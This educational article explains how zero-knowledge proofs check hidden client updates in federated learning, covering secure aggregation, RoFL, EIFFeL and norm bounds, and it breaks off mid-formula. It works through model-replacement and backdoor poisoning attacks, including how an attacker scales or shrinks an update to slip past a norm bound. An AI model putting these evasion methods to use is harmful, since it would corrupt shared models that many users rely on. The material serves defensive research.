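# Zero-knowledge checks on client updates in federated learning

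## What is a federated update, and why is it hidden from the server?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices, called clients. A central server coordinates the training. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. By 2021, Google was using the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and WeBank for predicting credit risk, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021).

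Even these changes can reveal private data, so cryptographers have designed protocols that hide each client's contribution and give the server only the total. A dishonest client can then send harmful changes that nobody inspects. Zero-knowledge checks address this by requiring each client to attach a proof that its hidden contribution passes a public test, such as a limit on its size. The proof reveals nothing else about the contribution. RoFL, EIFFeL and ACORN, three research systems from 2021 to 2023, work this way.

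### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks a random subset of the clients and sends each of them the current global model, a long list of parameters w. Each selected client then runs stochastic gradient descent, which means that it takes a small batch of its own examples, nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the model's error on that batch, and repeats this for a few passes over its data. It ends up with its own version of the model, w_k for client number k. The difference

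u_k = w_k − w

is the client's **update**. The server averages the updates, adds the average to w and sends the result out in the next round.

The average gives more weight to clients with more data. If client k trained on n_k examples and all the selected clients together trained on n, the new model is w + Σ (n_k/n)·u_k. Suppose an update from one client with 100 examples raises a parameter by 0.4, and an update from another with 300 examples lowers it by 0.2. The parameter then moves by (100 × 0.4 − 300 × 0.2)/400 = −0.05. The examples below weight all clients equally to keep the arithmetic short, which doesn't affect the argument.

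An update has as many entries as the model has parameters. One small network that McMahan and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits has 1,663,370 parameters, so every selected client uploads that many numbers per round. Uploading limits phones more than computation does, so their algorithm has clients do a lot of local training between uploads. This cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with having clients send a single gradient step each round.

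McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers on different sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The averaged network performed badly if the two had started from different random parameters, but if they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging therefore restarts every selected client from the same w in each round. However, the server receives only a vector from each client, and the algorithm doesn't check that the vector came from any training.

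### What an update gives away

An update contains less information than the data behind it, but sometimes not much less. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a language model whose input is a list of which words occur in a text. If the update is the gradient over everything the user has typed, the entries for words the user never typed are zero, so the non-zero entries reveal the user's vocabulary. Image networks and other dense models mix their inputs more thoroughly and are harder to attack, but Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) point out in *RoFL* that attackers have reconstructed training data from these models' gradients too.

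The server needs only the sum of the updates to compute the next model. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol that gives the server this sum without revealing the individual updates. This kind of protocol is called **secure aggregation**. The server may still learn that somebody in this round's group typed a certain word, but it can't tell who.

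### Masks that cancel in the sum

To hide their updates, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. For example, suppose clients A, B and C hold the single-entry updates 5, 12 and 8, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so results wrap around like the hours on a clock. A and B agree on the mask 37, A and C on 81, and B and C on 64.

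| Client | Update | Masks applied | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +37, +81 | 23 |
| B | 12 | −37, +64 | 39 |
| C | 8 | −81, −64 | 63 |

The server adds 23, 39 and 63 to get 125, which wraps around to 25. This equals 5 + 12 + 8, the sum of the clients' updates, because each mask was added once and subtracted once. The server learns nothing else from the three values. A's 23 could have come from any update from 0 to 99, depending on the masks, and all masks were equally likely. Real updates contain fractions and negative numbers, so clients first convert them to whole numbers in a fixed range, and designers choose a modulus large enough that the true total never wraps around.

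A mask must be as long as the update, and sending a million random numbers to every other client would be impractical. Bonawitz and colleagues instead have each pair of clients agree on a short seed, which both expand into the same long mask with a pseudorandom generator. The pair can agree on the seed through the server without the server learning it, using Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Each client publishes a public key and keeps a matching secret key, then combines its own secret key with the other's public key to get the same seed.

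Phones can also lose their connection. If C drops out before sending its value, the server holds 23 + 39 = 62, which still contains A's mask of 81 and B's mask of 64. The server can't recover the true total of 17 without knowing those masks. To prepare for this, every client splits its secret key into shares at the start and gives one to each of the other clients. Any t shares are enough to reconstruct the key, while t − 1 reveal nothing about it. When C drops out, the remaining clients send the server their shares of C's key, which it uses to recompute and remove C's masks.

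That repair creates a new risk, because C may only have been slow. If its 63 arrives after the server has rebuilt its masks, the server can add back 81 and 64 and learn C's update, 8. A server could also cause this on purpose by lying that C had dropped out. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore add a private mask on top of the pairwise ones. If C's private mask is 50, C sends 13, and removing the pairwise masks gives the server 58 instead of 8. C also distributes shares of the seed for its private mask. During unmasking, an honest surviving client releases its share of C's key if C dropped out, or its share of C's private seed if C delivered its update, but never both.

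Cryptographers consider two kinds of adversary. A **semi-honest** party, also known as honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the messages it gets. A **malicious** party may deviate in any way, including by lying about dropouts. The double mask alone does not protect against a malicious server, which could tell half of the survivors that C had dropped out and the other half that C had delivered its update, and so collect both kinds of share. The version of the protocol that guards against malicious parties adds a round in which the clients sign the list of survivors and check one another's signatures before they release any shares. If the server may also collude with just under a third of the clients, t must exceed two thirds of the total number of clients.

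A malicious server could still get around the masks, for example by sending particular clients models crafted to make those clients' updates leak through the sum. Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, prove their system secure on the assumption that this doesn't happen, and note that clients could guard against it by comparing short fingerprints of the models they received.

Masking adds moderate overhead as long as clients stay online. For about a thousand clients with updates of a million 16-bit entries, Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that each client sends and receives 1.73 times as much data as it would if it uploaded its update unmasked. Dropouts slow the server considerably. With 500 clients and 100,000 entries, it needed 2 seconds when everyone stayed and 143 seconds when 30% dropped out, because it had to regenerate the masks that each missing client shared with each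 remaining client.

Pairing every client with every other also becomes impractical as the number of clients grows. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) showed that each client needs to share masks with only a few neighbours, and that the number of neighbours grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. With 10,000 clients, each one shares masks with 3% of the others. It can still be sure that the server will see its update only in a sum with at least 5,000 others, even if 5% of the clients are corrupt and another 5% drop out. RoFL and ACORN both build on this design. More recent protocols aim to reduce the waiting between rounds of messages. In *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), each contributing client sends one message whenever it is ready.

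### One client against twenty-nine

Secure aggregation guarantees only privacy. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that their protocol doesn't verify that inputs are well-formed. The server would notice an obviously nonsensical total and could rerun the round with other clients, but a client that sent, say, double its real values would be hard to detect.

An attacker can do much more than double its update. Suppose the server selects 30 clients, and an attacker who controls one of them wants to raise some parameter by 0.6. The other 29 each send 0.01. If the attacker sends 0.6, the parameter moves by only (0.6 + 0.29)/30, or about 0.03. If it multiplies its update by 30 and sends 18, the parameter moves by (18 + 0.29)/30, or about 0.61. This is close to the 0.6 the attacker wanted, because the server's division by 30 cancels the attacker's multiplication by 30. The same method works for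 all the parameters at once, so one client can replace the global model with a model of its own.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues introduced this attack, which they called model replacement, in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). To turn the global model into X, the attacker submits the update γ·(X − w), where the factor γ cancels the server's scaling of a single update. With a plain average, γ is the number of selected clients. If the server weights clients by their number of examples, γ is the total number of examples in the round divided by the attacker's own, as in the version in *Attack of the Tails* (2020). Some servers add only a fraction of the average to the model in each round, which requires a larger γ (Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 100 in an experiment with 10 clients per round). An attacker who doesn't know the right factor can start low and raise it from round to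 round while watching the global model.

The attack works best when training has nearly converged. By then the honest updates are small and point in different directions, so they mostly cancel out, and the combined update consists mainly of the attacker's contribution.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practical systems than slow poisoning over many rounds. One obstacle is that the server picks clients at random, so an attacker with one phone among millions may wait a very long time to be selected. Bagdasaryan and colleagues respond that deployed models keep training after they have converged, so the right moment to attack keeps recurring, and that a security hole is dangerous even if it can be exploited only occasionally. Both points seem right. An attacker who controls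 more devices is selected more often, and a single selection can be enough if the server averages updates without protection.

Secure aggregation makes the attack even easier. In the example with three clients, suppose C triples its update from 8 to 24. It then sends 79 instead of 63, and both look like random numbers. The total rises from 25 to 41, but the server cannot tell which client changed it.

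### Kinds of poisoning

Multiplying an update is one form of **model poisoning**, in which the attacker crafts the update directly and ignores the training procedure. In **data poisoning**, the attacker follows the procedure but feeds it bad data, typically real examples with false labels. Data poisoning is easier to carry out because it doesn't require access to the training software. It also has less effect on an average, because training determines the size of the update. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that 8 clients using model poisoning had the same effect as 400 using data poisoning.

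Attackers also have different aims. Some want a **backdoor**, which makes the model behave wrongly on inputs they choose while it stays accurate on everything else. In examples from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an image classifier labels green cars as birds, and a keyboard completes a certain sentence with a brand name. These backdoors respond to unaltered inputs. Other backdoors respond only to an artificial trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, that somebody has to add to the image. Untargeted attacks aim to make the model worse on any input.

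Researchers disagree about whether backdoors or untargeted attacks are the bigger threat. Lycklama and colleagues focus on backdoors because they expect the server to eventually notice an untargeted attack when accuracy stops improving. Shejwalkar and colleagues focus on untargeted attacks, which they think can affect many users and go undetected for a long time. The answer probably depends on how much damage the untargeted attack does. The server would notice if the model stopped learning, but a loss of two percentage points, which one of Shejwalkar and colleagues' attacks achieved, could easily be mistaken for another training problem. Ordinary accuracy tests don't detect backdoors at all.

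Shejwalkar and colleagues also argue, with some justification, that the literature greatly overstates what attackers can do. Papers often assume that a quarter of the clients are compromised, which would mean 250 million phones for an app like Gboard, with about a billion installations. The researchers consider model poisoning unlikely when the clients are a few dozen banks or hospitals that are bound by contract and run professionally maintained software. It remains a problem for open systems with millions of phones, where nobody can ensure that every participant is honest.

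A server that could see the updates could defend against malicious ones, for example by discarding those that differ too much from the rest, or by shrinking any update whose length exceeds a limit before averaging. Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding individual updates from the server. The clients can do the shrinking themselves, but the server has to trust them to do it, and a malicious client won't. The server therefore needs a way to confirm that a hidden update u passes a public test, written Valid(u) and called a **validation predicate**. The most common one is a **norm bound**, which limits the update's size, measured as either the length of the vector (the L2 norm) or its largest entry, ignoring signs (the L∞ norm). For the update (3, −4), the L2 norm is 5 and the L∞ norm is 4.

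### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Before a client can prove anything about a hidden number, it has to fix which number it means by publishing a **commitment**, a value it computes from the number and some randomness. The commitment must reveal nothing about the number (hiding), and the client must be unable to pass it off later as a commitment to a different number (binding).

ACORN uses Pedersen commitments, which can be illustrated with small numbers. In this example, arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 is kept, and the numbers 2 and 3 are public. To commit to 5, a client draws a random number, say 7, and publishes 2⁵ × 3⁷, which leaves remainder 18. An observer learns nothing about the 5 from the 18, because every other number from 0 to 10 also gives 18 with the right randomness (6 does with 0). The client could cheat by finding such an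 alternative, which takes only a short search with numbers this small. Real systems use number systems so large that no known method finds one in feasible time.

Pedersen commitments also suit secure aggregation because anyone can add committed numbers without opening them. For example, a commitment to 5 with randomness 7 is 2⁵ × 3⁷, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. A commitment to 3 with randomness 2 is 2³ × 3², which leaves 3. Multiplying the two commitments gives 18 × 3, which leaves 8, the commitment to 5 + 3 with randomness 7 + 2.

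A **zero-knowledge proof** is a procedure by which one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a statement about secret data is true, while the verifier learns nothing else about the data. Here is a small one, due to the cryptographer Claus Schnorr. Still working modulo 23, the prover has published 2 and claims to know a secret x for which 3ˣ leaves remainder 2. (It does, and x is 7.)

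1. The prover draws a random number, say 4, and sends 3⁴, which leaves 12.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge between 0 and 10, say 5.
3. The prover multiplies its secret by the challenge, adds its random number and gets 5 × 7 + 4 = 39. Powers of 3 repeat after eleven steps here, so it can send the remainder of 39 after division by 11, which is 6.
4. The verifier checks that 3⁶ equals 12 × 2⁵. Both leave 16, and it accepts.

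An honest prover always passes, because the check is the prover's own sum written in the exponent. This property is called **completeness**. A prover who doesn't know x can guess one challenge in advance and work backwards to a first message that lets them answer it. If they could answer two different challenges after the same first message, they could subtract one answer from the other and calculate x. A cheating prover therefore passes one time in eleven. With numbers of realistic size, the chance of cheating successfully is negligible, which is called **soundness**.

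The cheat's method also explains why the verifier learns nothing about x. Anyone who chooses the challenge first can write down a complete exchange that looks exactly like a real one without knowing anything about x, so a real exchange can't contain information about x either. This is the **zero-knowledge** property, and it holds at least when the verifier draws its challenges at random. Bell and colleagues use a variant of this proof in ACORN and make the server commit to its challenge beforehand, so that a malicious server can't tailor the challenge.

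For an update, the client has to prove a longer statement. It commits to u and proves that the committed u satisfies Valid(u). It must also prove that the masked vector it sent contains the same u. Otherwise, it could commit to a harmless update, prove that one small, and mask a different one. In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues suggested zero-knowledge proofs that inputs lie in the right range, but set them aside because even one such proof, with the best techniques they knew, would have required more resources than their entire protocol. RoFL and ACORN use a newer proof system, Bulletproofs, whose proofs grow only logarithmically with the size of the statement.

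## What does an accepted proof guarantee?

When the server accepts a client's proof, it can rely only on the fact that the hidden update u satisfies Valid(u) = 1. If the test is a norm bound of 6, the update's length is at most 6. The server doesn't know how the client arrived at u. The client may have trained on its own photographs, trained on photographs with false labels, or made up the numbers and scaled them down to meet the bound.

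The same is true of more demanding tests. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) describes a framework in which the members of a federation, such as a group of hospitals, choose what each client must prove. A hospital might have to show that its model's error on data it has committed to is below a limit. The server then admits any contribution that satisfies the rule, even one that doesn't improve the shared model, and the proof doesn't show that the committed data is genuine.

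### Secure aggregation with verified inputs

Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *EIFFeL*, give a formal definition of what such a system should achieve, which they call secure aggregation with verified inputs. It has an integrity condition and a privacy condition. Write C for the set of clients in a round and C_H for the honest ones. The integrity condition requires the protocol to output, except with negligible probability,

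U_valid = Σ u_i, summed over the clients in a set C_valid,

where Valid(u_i) = 1 for every client in C_valid, and C_H ⊆ C_valid ⊆ C. In words, every update in the total passes the test, and the total includes every honest client. A protocol that merely stops when it detects a bad update doesn't qualify, because one attacker could then block training by sending a bad update in every round.

The condition allows C_valid to contain malicious clients. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues write the total as the sum of all honest updates plus the "well-formed updates of some malicious clients". In the masking example, A sends 5 and B sends 12. Suppose the test accepts any number from −20 to 20 and C is malicious. If C sends 24, the protocol must exclude that update, and the total is 17. If C sends 20, the protocol must include it, which makes the total 37, and with other accepted values C can bring the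 total as low as −3.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) builds this freedom into its definition. Whatever the malicious clients do, the server must end up with a total that it could have received if they had followed the protocol with some choice of valid inputs. This still limits what they can do. With a norm bound B, m malicious clients out of n can move the average by at most mB/n. In the earlier example, the attacker faced 29 honest clients and needed to send a value of 18 to move a parameter by 0.6. If no entry may exceed 0.05, the attacker can move the parameter by at most 0.05/30, or about 0.0017, per round. The same change would then take at least 360 rounds, even if the honest clients' updates did nothing to reverse it.

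The privacy condition covers a malicious server that pools everything it sees with the malicious clients. Together they may learn only that each honest update passes the test, plus whatever the sum of the honest updates reveals. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues require that a simulator, an efficient program given only this sum and the list of honest clients, can produce a fake record of the protocol that nobody can feasibly tell from a real one. As with Schnorr's proof, a record that anyone with this information could fake reveals nothing more. The simulator gets the honest sum instead of the full total because malicious clients can always subtract their own updates. In the example, C can subtract its 20 from the total of 37 and learn that A and B sent 17 between them.

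In EIFFeL, the clients check one another's proofs under the server's supervision. It meets both conditions if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious, which means at most 32 out of 100. The definition assumes the server will protect integrity, because a server that wants a good model has no reason to let a bad update through. That seems fair for a company training its own model, but less convincing for a group of hospitals that share one. George and colleagues have the server prove that it combined the admitted contributions correctly.

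EIFFeL's protection depends on the predicate, because neither condition covers training or harm. A server could choose a predicate that accepts every vector, and EIFFeL would satisfy the definition without stopping any attack.

### Bad tests and false proofs

A poisoned update can enter the total if the predicate accepts it. The **false-negative rate**, FN, is the share of poisoned updates from a given attack that the predicate accepts. An update that the predicate rejects can still enter if the client gets the verifiers to accept a false proof. The **soundness error**, ε, is the probability that a cheating client gets a false statement accepted.

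Consider a poisoned update drawn at random from the attack. With probability FN it passes the test, and the client can then prove this truthfully, so the server accepts it. With probability 1 − FN it fails the test, and the client has to cheat, which succeeds with probability ε. Adding the two cases gives

P(accepted) = FN + (1 − FN)·ε.

Strictly speaking, this is an upper limit, because ε describes the best chance that any cheating client has.

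For EIFFeL, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give a soundness error ε of (2M − 2)/|F|, where M is the number of multiplications in the test and |F| is the number of values in the number system. A false proof passes only if the server randomly draws one of roughly 2M unlucky values. Their tests need fewer than 40,000 multiplications, and their number system has about 7 × 10¹⁶ values, so ε is about 80,000/(7 × 10¹⁶), or roughly 10⁻¹².

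Suppose now that the predicate misses 20% of the poisoned updates, a figure chosen only for illustration. The server accepts a poisoned update with probability

0.2 + 0.8 × 10⁻¹² = 0.2000000000008.

Doubling the length of the numbers from 56 to 112 bits would reduce ε to about 10⁻²⁹, but the probability would still be 20%. The server needs a better test to lower that figure, because better cryptography can only reduce ε.

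Designers sometimes accept a larger soundness error to save computation. Lycklama and colleagues offer an option for L∞ bounds in which the server checks only a random selection of the update's entries, chosen after the client has committed to all of them. If the server checks 5% of the entries and 100 entries break the bound, the client goes undetected with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. With FN at 20%, this raises the acceptance probability from 20% to 20.5%, which may be acceptable given the computation saved. However, if only one entry breaks the bound, the client goes undetected 95% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues can't rule out an attack that changes so few entries, but they think it would have to be extremely sophisticated.

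The risk adds up over a long training run. If attackers submit N poisoned updates, the server accepts N × P(accepted) of them on average. Suppose 0.1% of all clients are malicious and the server picks 100 clients in each of 1,000 rounds. Attackers then fill about 100 of the 100,000 places, and about 20 of their updates enter the model because the test misses them. The expected number that enter through a false proof is 80 × 10⁻¹², or about one update in 12 billion such training runs. An attacker who needs only one accepted update has an 89% chance of success within ten attempts if the attempts are independent.

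The server could improve on this by banning every client whose proof fails. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of passing, a malicious client then gets an average of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 updates accepted before its first failure, however often the server would have picked it. But the ban helps only against clients that don't know in advance whether their updates will pass.

### Attackers who run the test themselves

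A malicious client knows the test, because a client can't prove that its update passes without knowing what the test is. In EIFFeL, the server publishes the predicate at the start of the round, before the clients send anything about their updates. A malicious client can run the predicate locally on candidate updates until one passes, and send only that one. If one malicious candidate in five passes, the client needs five attempts on average. The false-negative rate is then 20% for the candidates, but 100% for the malicious updates that the server receives. Because the client never submits a failing proof, the server never has a reason to ban it.

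An **adaptive attacker**, who knows the predicate and shapes the update to pass it, often doesn't need trial and error. To pass a norm bound, the attacker in *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces a poisoned update u with B·u/‖u‖, which points in the same direction and has length B, the maximum allowed. The table shows how a bound of 6 affects several two-entry updates.

| Update | Vector | Length | Result |
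|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (3, −4) | 5 | Accepted |
| Honest, with the signs reversed | (−3, 4) | 5 | Accepted |
| Poisoned | (8, 6) | 10 | Rejected |
| Poisoned, multiplied by 30 | (240, 180) | 300 | Rejected |
| Poisoned, shrunk to the bound | (4.8, 3.6) | 6 | Accepted |

Reversing the signs of a client's update pushes the model away from what it would have learned from the client's data. As *PoCQ* (2026) points out, this leaves every norm unchanged, so no norm bound can accept an honest update and reject its reversal. Data poisoning is just as certain to pass, because an attacker who trains on false labels can shrink, or clip, any update that exceeds the bound, as Lycklama and colleagues expect honest clients to do.

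The same predicate with the same bound therefore has a false-negative rate of 0% for the multiplied update and 100% for the shrunk one. A false-negative rate is meaningful only for a specific predicate and attack. Measured rates cover only the attacks that researchers tried, and an attacker who designs an update for this particular test may succeed much more often.

Fenaux and colleagues argue that the problem extends to all defences that discard unusual updates or limit each update's influence. Such a defence must accept some updates for the model to learn, so it will also accept a backdoor update that is close enough to the honest ones. In their experiments with norm bounds, one attacker among 20 clients could plant a backdoor at every threshold that left the model useful.

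Their general argument is informal and shows only that such an update gets through. An accepted update may still be too weak to do much damage. The shrunk update in the table has one fiftieth of the effect of the one multiplied by 30, so a norm bound can be worth having even when its false-negative rate is 100%. That rate measures only how often poisoned updates enter the total, and the server also needs to know how they affect it.

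Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that several servers could jointly run a test kept secret from clients, and leave a single-server version to future work. But honest clients couldn't clip their updates to fit a secret bound, and an attacker with several clients could probe the bound by sending updates of different sizes and watching which ones fail. Lycklama and colleagues say one advantage of norm bounds is that their protection doesn't depend on hiding the bound.

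### Honest updates that fail

The integrity condition requires the total to include every honest client's update, which is possible only if none of those updates fails the test. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume this by defining an honest client as one that follows the protocol and whose update passes. With this definition, they prove that EIFFeL accepts every honest client with probability 1. They justify the assumption by noting that a client can run the public test itself, and that a client whose update fails has no incentive to take part.

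Suppose a phone's owner writes in a rare dialect, and the phone trains exactly as instructed but produces an update so large that the predicate rejects it. The definition doesn't count this phone as an honest client, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. In practice, the rejection is a false positive. Among clients that really trained as instructed, the **false-positive rate** is the share whose updates the predicate rejects. If the server sets a norm bound that 90% of these clients' updates satisfy, the rate is 10%, but the theorem still holds because the definition excludes the rejected clients.

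The argument about incentives is weak, because the phone's owner has more to gain than most people from a model that learns the dialect, and the server's operator wants the data. EIFFeL's server can calculate its thresholds from a small public dataset, so clients whose data least resembles that dataset are probably the most likely to fail the check.

With clipping, no honest client has to be rejected for the size of its update, because each can shrink its update to fit the bound. But Lycklama and colleagues found that too tight a bound slows the model's progress, because honest clients have to shrink their updates a lot. A bound equal to the median length would affect half of all updates, so they set theirs at 1.5 times the median. Clipping works only for tests of size. If a test compares an update's direction with a reference direction, an honest client that fails can pass only by changing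 its update's direction, which changes what the model learns from it.

False positives also make a failed test poor evidence of malice. If 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious and no client runs the test before sending its update, a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 5% would lead the server to reject 8 poisoned updates and about 50 honest ones. If the server banned every client that failed, about six out of seven banned clients would be honest. It could loosen the bound to spare some honest clients, but attackers who do run the test first could then send larger poisoned updates.

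## How does RoFL prove a norm bound on a hidden update?

RoFL keeps the masks of secure aggregation but moves them into exponents. In ordinary masking, a client with an entry w and a mask r sends w + r. (Here w is one entry of the client's update, not the global model.) In RoFL the client sends a pair of numbers instead:

(gʷ·hʳ, gʳ)

The bases g and h are public, like the 2 and 3 in the earlier examples. The first number is a Pedersen commitment to w, with the mask as its randomness. The whole pair is an ElGamal commitment, and a client sends one for every entry of its update. The client's proofs refer to the same commitments that the server adds up, so the client can't prove something about one update and submit another.

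A Pedersen commitment alone could contain any number, so no amount of computing power can reveal w from it. Publishing the second number, gʳ, fixes r and therefore w. The client can then never claim that its commitment contains a different value, but w stays hidden only as long as nobody can compute discrete logarithms, which here means working out r from gʳ.

### Reading the sum

The clients agree on their masks and distribute shares of their keys as in earlier secure aggregation protocols. Suppose three clients each hold a single entry. Arithmetic is again modulo 23, with g = 2 and h = 3, and exponents are modulo 11.

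| Client | Entry w | Mask r | 2ʷ × 3ʳ | 2ʳ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 18 | 12 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Combined | 6 | 9 | 2 | 6 |

The server sees only the last two columns. It proceeds as follows.

1. It multiplies the clients' commitments and gets 2 and 6. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the 2 equals 2⁶ × 3⁹.
2. The unmasking step gives it the sum of the masks, 9. It checks that 2⁹ leaves 6, which it does.
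3. It removes 3⁹ by multiplying by 3², since 3¹¹ leaves 1. This gives 2 × 9 = 18.
4. It looks for the power of 2 that leaves 18 and finds 2⁶. The sum of the entries is 6.

The last step computes a discrete logarithm. The commitments hide values only if this problem is hard in general, but the server can solve it here because it knows that the answer is small. In an example from Lycklama and colleagues, the total fits in 32 bits, and standard methods can search the four billion candidates in roughly a hundred thousand steps. The masks are random numbers of about 252 bits, which are too large to find this way.

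### Why the server has to check the masks

If clients used ordinary masking and attached a sound norm proof, a client could still add anything to the total by using a wrong mask. In the first masking example, with arithmetic modulo 100, client C had the entry 8 and its masks added up to 55, so it sent 63. If C sends 79 instead, this could be an entry of 24 with the correct mask of 55, or an entry of 8 with a wrong mask of 71. C can truthfully prove that 8 is within the bound and claim that its mask was 71. When the server removes the correct masks, the total is 16 too high.

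Lycklama and colleagues point out that the masks inside all the commitments only have to add up to the total that the server reconstructs during unmasking, so each client doesn't have to prove that it derived its own masks correctly. They consider such a proof far too demanding, because the client would have to show in zero knowledge that it carried out the key agreements and ran the pseudorandom generator over the whole length of the update. If two colluding clients use masks that are wrong by opposite amounts, the errors cancel and the sum is still correct.

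The second number in each pair makes this check possible. If C uses a mask of 7 instead of 6, it sends 4 and 13. The product of the second numbers is then 12 instead of 6, and the server notices. C could try to put the wrong mask only into the first number and send 4 and 18. The second numbers would then pass the check, and the server would read a total of 3 instead of 6. Each client therefore also proves that both numbers in a pair contain the same r, using a proof similar to Schnorr's. (With full-size numbers, C couldn't choose the false total, because it would have to know which power of g equals h. But it could still ruin the round.)

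If the masks don't match, the server can tell that someone cheated but not who, so it abandons the round and tries again with other clients. One malicious client could therefore hold up training by using a wrong mask every time the server selects it. A failed norm proof is easier to handle because the server can identify the client and discard its update. Bell and colleagues list RoFL as a protocol that validates inputs but isn't robust to clients that send invalid ones. It also doesn't meet Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' integrity condition, which rules out protocols that merely stop.

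### Bounding the largest entry

To prove an L∞ bound, a client shows that every committed entry lies in a permitted range. RoFL uses the range proofs from *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2018). These were designed mainly for cryptocurrencies, where a payer may want to hide an amount but has to prove that it isn't negative.

The proof works with binary digits. To show that a committed number lies between 0 and 7, the prover commits to three digits b₂, b₁ and b₀ and shows two things about them:

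- Each digit satisfies b × (b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do.
- The committed number equals 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀.

Three binary digits can't represent a number above 7, so the committed number must be in the range. Random challenges combine all the equations into one claim, so the prover doesn't have to prove each one separately. The claim is that multiplying two long lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products gives a stated result. The prover then uses a fresh challenge to fold both lists to half their length, and repeats this until each list has one number left. Each fold adds two elements to the proof. Doubling the number of digits takes one more fold, so it also adds only two elements.

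A client can cover its entire update with one such proof. For ℓ entries of b bits each, Lycklama and colleagues give the proof's size as 2(log₂ b + log₂ ℓ) + 4 group elements, which are the same kind of number that makes up the commitments. With 262,144 entries of 8 bits, this comes to 2(3 + 18) + 4 = 46 elements. A separate proof for each entry would take 10 elements, for a total of about 2.6 million. The upload still grows in proportion to the model's size, because for every entry the client has to send a commitment and a proof that the commitment's two halves match.

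The client doesn't have to wait for the server to send challenges. It computes each challenge by hashing everything it has written so far, a technique known as the Fiat–Shamir transform. A client that changes an earlier message to suit the challenge gets a different challenge. Bulletproofs also need no trusted setup, in which someone generates special public parameters and must be trusted to have done so honestly. Lycklama and colleagues tested Groth16, a proof system that has much shorter proofs but needs such a setup. Groth16 was far slower for clients, mainly because, unlike Bulletproofs, it can't prove ranges directly on Pedersen commitments.

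RoFL states the permitted range as 0 to B, but entries of an update can be negative. Adding B to every entry turns a range from −B to B into one that starts at zero, and the server can do this itself by multiplying the commitment by g^B. The client first rounds each entry to an 8- or 16-bit integer, choosing up or down at random so that the rounding errors average out. For example, 3.3 becomes 3 with probability 70% and 4 with probability 30%. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests, rounding reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

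### Bounding the length

An L2 bound requires the sum of the squares of all the update's entries to be less than B². The server can add committed numbers without help, but it can't square them, so the client has to supply commitments to the squares.

For each entry w with commitment c = gʷhʳ, the client sends a second commitment c′ = g^(w²)·h^(r′), with fresh randomness r′. It then has to show that c′ really contains the square of the number in c. The proof rests on the identity

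c′ = cʷ · h^(r′ − wr).

Raising c to the power w gives g^(w²)·h^(wr), and the last factor in the identity corrects the randomness. For example, client A in the table has w = 2, r = 4 and c = 2. It commits to the square, 4, with randomness 3, which gives 2⁴ × 3³, or 18. The identity holds because 2² × 3^(3 − 8) is the same as 4 × 3⁶, which also gives 18. If a client proves that it knows a single w that fits both c and this identity, it must have put w² into c′.

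The server multiplies all the c′ to get a commitment to the sum of the squares, and the client adds a range proof that this sum is below B².

Proving that the sum of squares is within the bound isn't enough by itself, because the sum can wrap around. Suppose arithmetic in the exponents is modulo 97 and the sum of squares may be at most 2. An update whose only non-zero entry is 14 should fail, because 14² is 196. But 196 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 97, so the update passes. An attacker can find such values deliberately, because square roots modulo a prime are easy to compute and about half of all remainders have one.

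RoFL prevents this by also requiring every entry to be smaller than B. No honest update fails this check, since one entry can't be larger than the norm of the whole update. In the example, each entry can then only be −1, 0 or 1, so the sum of squares can't reach 97 unless the update has at least 97 entries. In practice, the squares of 262,144 16-bit entries add up to less than 2⁵⁰, far below the point where RoFL's exponents wrap around, which is about 2²⁵².

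The server also has to choose B. It can train on public data to see how long a typical update is, or ask the clients to report the lengths of their updates and set B from the median. The clients don't have to prove that their reports are true, because a minority of false reports can't move the median beyond the range of the honest ones. The server does learn each client's reported length, which Lycklama and colleagues regard as a marginal loss of privacy.

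### Checking a random subset

Range proofs account for most of the computation. For an L∞ bound, RoFL can skip nearly all of them by checking only a random selection of entries. The server draws this selection after the client has committed to the whole update, because a client that knew the selection in advance could keep those entries small and make the others as large as it liked.

Suppose M of the ℓ entries exceed the bound and the server checks k of them. The cheat goes unnoticed only if all k come from the ℓ − M permissible entries, which happens with probability

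C(ℓ − M, k) / C(ℓ, k),

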